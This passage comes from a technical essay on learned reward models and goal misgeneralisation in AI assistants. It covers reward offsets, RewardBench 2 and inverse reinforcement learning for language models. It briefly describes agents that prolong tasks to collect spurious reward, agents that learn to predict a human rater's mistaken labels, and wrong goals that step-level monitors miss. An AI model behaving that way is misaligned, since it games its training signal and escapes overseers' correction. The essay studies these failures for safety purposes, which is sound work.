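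The comparisons therefore determine the score only up to an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by such an amount. Their lemmas state that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. The policy in question maximises the score minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The solution is

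$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding $c(x)$ to the score multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$, so nothing changes.

A real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so its offsets can't vary independently from prompt to prompt. They depend on how the network generalises, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't correct them. Some developers fix the offset by convention, shifting the scores so that they average zero for each prompt.

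### When a reply decides what comes next

The offset can do harm once an agent's replies affect which context it faces next. The following example is derived from the lemma, not taken from a published experiment.

An assistant is helping a customer with a broken printer. It can ask for the printer's model (reply 1) or suggest reinstalling the driver (reply 2). Neither reply earns any reward by itself. After the customer responds, the assistant sends a final message. The best final message is worth 0.6 after reply 1 and 0.5 after reply 2, so the assistant should send reply 1.

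Suppose that people compared final messages only with alternatives in the same conversation. A reward model that adds 1 to every final message after reply 2 fits their choices equally well. Ignoring discounting, the learned totals are

$$\text{reply 1: }0+0.6=0.6,\qquad \text{reply 2: }0+(0.5+1)=1.5$$

and the assistant sends reply 2, with a transfer loss of 0.1. It makes this mistake whenever the offset after reply 2 exceeds the offset after reply 1 by more than 0.1.

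Making the scores average zero after each reply doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the two possible final messages are worth 0.6 and 0.4 after reply 1, and 0.5 and 0.1 after reply 2. Subtracting each pair's average gives the best message a score of 0.1 after reply 1 and 0.2 after reply 2, so the assistant still chooses reply 2, even though reply 1 can lead to a better final message.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained policy contains an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which differs from the true reward by $\beta\log Z(x)$. This missing term is the value of the prompt, meaning the most reward any policy could earn there after subtracting the penalty. Every context therefore has a value of zero under the implicit reward, so an agent planning with it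 would have no reason to prefer either printer conversation. The log-probabilities that failed as a reward in the two-room example also give every state a value of zero.

Comparing whole conversations would reveal the offset, because both conversations start from the same customer message and one is worth 0.1 more. An offset on a later context could then remain only if an opposite amount on the earlier reply cancelled it, which is potential shaping. This shaping would do no harm until the same reply led to a different context, for example because the assistant could now look up the printer's model itself.

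People may also judge the first reply by what they expect to follow. Its score then includes part of the value of the next context, based on the tools and customers they had in mind. Adding the scores of later messages would count that part twice.

### What counts as a new environment for an assistant

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or parts of words) written so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the state. These dynamics are the same for every prompt, but they cover only the text that the model writes. When a customer, search engine or computer program responds, the next state also depends on that response.

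Giving an assistant a new tool adds actions and can change what existing ones do. According to the results on added actions, existing behaviour predicts the use of a new action only if that action amounts to a mixture of old ones. Sending a payment isn't a mixture of ways to write text, so its score depends on how the reward model happens to generalise. Removing a tool is less of a problem if the remaining actions still have the same effects.

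Longer tasks can lead to contexts that nobody judged, and small offsets in the reward add up over more steps. If the reward model adds 0.01 per step in one kind of context, an agent that stays there for 100 steps collects 1 extra point, so it may learn to prolong the task.

Using the reward model to train a different language model does not change the formal environment if the prompts and possible replies stay the same. However, the new model will write different replies, including some that the reward model scores inaccurately. Better data from the same environment could reduce these errors.

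### Using a reward model to train a different model

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct reply above three incorrect ones. Models typically scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best model scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

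The researchers then used reward models in two ways. In one test, a language model called Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a 0.87 correlation with the quality of the chosen replies. In the other test, the researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu by reinforcement learning. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks in the last column below.

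| Reward models | Benchmark score | Choosing among 16 replies | Training Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately poor ones built on Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

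The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best of the 17 at choosing among replies, but training with it raised Tulu's average by only 0.4 points. A reward model built on Tulu raised the average by 6.1 points, though it scored only 49.8 on the benchmark. The gap is surprising because Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training. The gap persisted when the researchers changed how strongly they penalized departures from the original policy.

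Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own model instead of reusing the reward model itself. They don't establish why lineage matters. One plausible explanation is that training pushes the policy towards replies that the reward model scores too highly, and a reward model of the same lineage makes fewer such errors on the replies Tulu tends to write. The experiment used only one policy model, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

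None of these tests would detect a prompt-dependent offset. The benchmark and the choice among 16 replies both compare replies to the same prompt, so adding 1,000 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 1,000 from every score for another would leave the results of both tests unchanged. A reward model could therefore get a perfect score and still mislead the assistant in the printer example.

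### Reward models on unfamiliar tasks

Benchmarks of reward models can overstate how well they generalise. *OpenReward* (2025), which introduces a reward model for judging long answers that require research, reports that the training data of several competitors overlap substantially with the original RewardBench. Its own model improved less on that benchmark than on others. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench and its successor agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the original.

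Process reward models score each step of an answer instead of only the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how autonomous language-model systems fail, notes that the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics, where one can often check a step by itself. This doesn't show that they can detect an agent that pursues the wrong objective over a long task, where every step of a well-executed plan may look correct even if the plan serves the wrong end.

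### Inferring rewards from a language model's behaviour

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models, trying to recover a reward they already knew. They used a toxicity classifier to train small models, with 135 to 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then treated each trained model as the demonstrator and inferred its reward from 20,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply from before training and one from after.

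Retraining one of the original models with a reward inferred by standard inverse reinforcement learning left about 9% of its replies toxic, compared with 4% for the true reward. The paper's own method, which gives extra weight to pairs that the learned reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally, reached 6%. The retraining used the same task and type of model as the original training, so it shows that a recovered reward can be useful but not that it transfers.

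The reward's measured accuracy also depended on the metric. On one model, the variant that best distinguished toxic from non-toxic replies had a STARC distance of 0.82 from the true reward, compared with 0.69 and 0.71 for the standard methods. The paper's text states that its self-supervised version had the lowest distance, but its table shows the opposite.

Patel and colleagues also prove that their method shrinks the feasible set, because it requires a wider margin between the two scores in difficult pairs. But for the linear rewards in the proof, any reward that meets the original margins can meet the wider ones if we multiply all its scores by a large enough number. The wider margins therefore rule out small scales, but they still allow every ranking of replies that the original margins allowed.

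Learned rewards can also improve reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapted AIRL to worked solutions in arithmetic, medicine and general science. A network trained only to tell expert solutions from the model's own might rely on writing style. They therefore counted the model's solutions as good examples when the final answer matched the expert's, and added expert solutions with errors deliberately inserted as bad examples.

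Fanconi and colleagues tested three language models on three datasets, comparing the learned reward with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy the expert solutions. The learned reward did better in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. On the arithmetic problems, for example, one model solved 85.8% with the learned reward and 70.1% with fine-tuning. This count of seven slightly favours the new method because it uses the best of three versions in each case. The learned rewards also transferred to other tasks and language models in most of the settings they tried.

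*rePIRL* also learns a score for every token from expert solutions, but its algorithm uses a check of the final answer too. Classical methods would have to sum over every possible text, so Wu and colleagues estimate the sum from texts that the current policy generates. With two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, they report better results than earlier methods on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. They favor recovering a reward partly because developers can add other terms to it, such as a penalty for needlessly long reasoning. This works as intended only if the recovered reward has the right scale, as with a subsidy added to a learned reward.

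*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy examples, is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. The paper also extracts a kind of reward, a score for each token, from the fine-tuned model. Further training on these scores improved the model's ability to follow instructions. In all four studies, the model only appended text to a prompt, so they don't test whether a recovered reward still works when an action has new consequences.

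### When the reward is right but the agent learns another goal

A policy can go wrong in a new environment even if every reward in training was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one it was trained on. They compare this to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, since several goals can explain success in training.

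Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game where the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59% of test levels. An agent that runs to the right often touches the coin by accident, so this figure doesn't show that the agent was looking for it.

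Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go to the coin. In those levels, running right and reaching the coin required different behaviour, so the reward favoured the intended goal. The second set of doors in the two-room example works the same way.

Longer tasks can also reveal a wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, using shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

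Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The examples were equally consistent with asking for missing information and with always asking a question first.

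### Later findings on goal misgeneralisation

A few varied training levels aren't always enough to rule out a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one, and the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent with the wrong goal then gets an average reward at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average can produce that agent.

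Experiments in three maze games varied how many levels distinguished the goals, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training, agents learned the intended goal only when the share of these levels was about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule.

They compared this with training that concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In theory, if the agent's worst shortfall in any level is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, its average loss is at most $\varepsilon$ for any mix of those levels. In practice, these methods usually learned the intended goal from fewer distinguishing levels. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible result exactly, succeeded at every nonzero fraction of distinguishing levels they tested. When the method had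 to estimate that result instead, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests.

This approach resembles asking for demonstrations where the learned reward might fail, but it requires correct rewards in the rare levels. Developers may not have correct rewards there when the reward is a learned model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in exactly such cases.

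An agent's goal can also depend on the order of its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Most learned to find one object and then another. Every agent then chose between objects in 276 new combinations. In about 90% of the combinations held back for testing, a single score per object predicted which one an agent would choose more often, so the agents had consistent preferences that their training had not specified.

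Preferences from the first training stage persisted after the second, even for features the second stage didn't reward. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Developers therefore can't assume that the same feature will always have the most influence. The persistence of early goals is relevant to AI assistants because developers train them in several stages, though the mazes are much simpler than language.

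Human raters are a source of ambiguity for assistants. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained to label computer code using a human engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The agent could learn to predict either the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Both policies are perfect in training, but they differ on code designed to fool the engineer.

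### How much of a person's values must an agent learn?

If the range of deployments is known, an agent needs to learn only the parts of a person's values that affect its behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues' investment model, for example, transferred exactly although 247 numbers in its reward remained unknown. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a reward must be known up to a constant if it has to work for every small change in the dynamics. Even such a reward covers only a fixed set of states and actions, so it would have no values for a tool that nobody has built yet.

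An assistant that drafts emails for one person to review needs to know how formal that person likes to be. It may not need to know how the person weighs privacy against convenience while nobody else sees the drafts. But if the assistant can later search private files and send messages by itself, that trade-off affects much of what it does.

One view is that developers should learn only such narrow, local preferences. There is less to learn, and people can test the result on the tasks the assistant will do. Skalse and Abate think it will never be realistic to remove all ambiguity and all errors in the model of the demonstrator, except possibly in very narrow domains. They also note that a reward used only to imitate someone doesn't have to match that person's true intentions. In an unfamiliar situation, the assistant can ask. Amin and colleagues' results on repeated tasks support this view,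 since the number of serious mistakes stays bounded as long as someone notices each one and demonstrates what to do.

The opposing view is that new situations demand a fuller model of what people value. Users bring tasks that the developers didn't expect, and an agent's own actions can take it into new contexts. Local preferences are also often means to an end. The driver's preference for the motorway, for example, makes sense only while exit A is open. Nearly every real conversation differs somewhat from the training data, so an assistant needs some idea of what matters to know when to ask for help. If it has learned about traffic lights but not schools, it has no reason to ask before choosing a road past a school.

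Both views are compatible with the same theorems, but they differ on whether developers can keep deployments within a known range and notice departures before they cause serious harm. Developers often can when an assistant has a fixed set of tools and a person reviews its work. Learning narrow preferences is then the better choice because it takes fewer resources and is easier to test. The case for narrow preferences is much weaker for an agent that works unsupervised for days and can obtain new tools.

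Developers need a fuller model, but as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, a person's values can't be separated from their mistakes using behaviour alone. Until developers can justify the extra assumptions a fuller model requires, it is safer to limit which tools such an agent can use and have it plan cautiously where the data don't support its scores.

### Which assumptions fail for deployed models

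Most of the theorems assume a finite set of states that is small enough to list. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ sequences of just ten tokens, and Wu and colleagues describe the state space as almost infinite. The matrices for the rank test would therefore be too large to build. An engineer could apply the test to a simplified model of the task with a few dozen types of context, but the result would depend on whether the simplification kept the differences that matter.

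The theorems also assume known dynamics. Developers know exactly how a token extends a text, but not how a customer will respond or what a website will display next month. People may change their behaviour once they know they are dealing with an AI system.

Human demonstrators and raters are often far from optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) lists limited skill, limited resources and corrupted data as common causes. It combines several imperfect demonstrators by assuming a limit on how far each one falls short, so it doesn't need a formula for their mistakes or a ranking of them. Someone still has to supply those limits, which is difficult when people judge long programs or technical arguments that they can't fully check, because they don't know how often they are wrong.

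The definition of transfer loss assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the learned reward in the target environment, but a deployed assistant usually keeps the policy it learned in training and doesn't use the reward model again. The CoinRun agent's reward was already correct, so identifying the reward perfectly would not have helped it. To benefit from a transferable reward, developers have to retrain the assistant in the new environment or use the reward to choose among its actions there.

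These failures weaken the positive results more than the negative ones, because a guarantee no longer applies when its assumptions are false, while a counterexample needs only one situation in which the learned reward misleads the agent. The printer example has two possible replies and two later contexts, and a deployed assistant can easily face similar choices.
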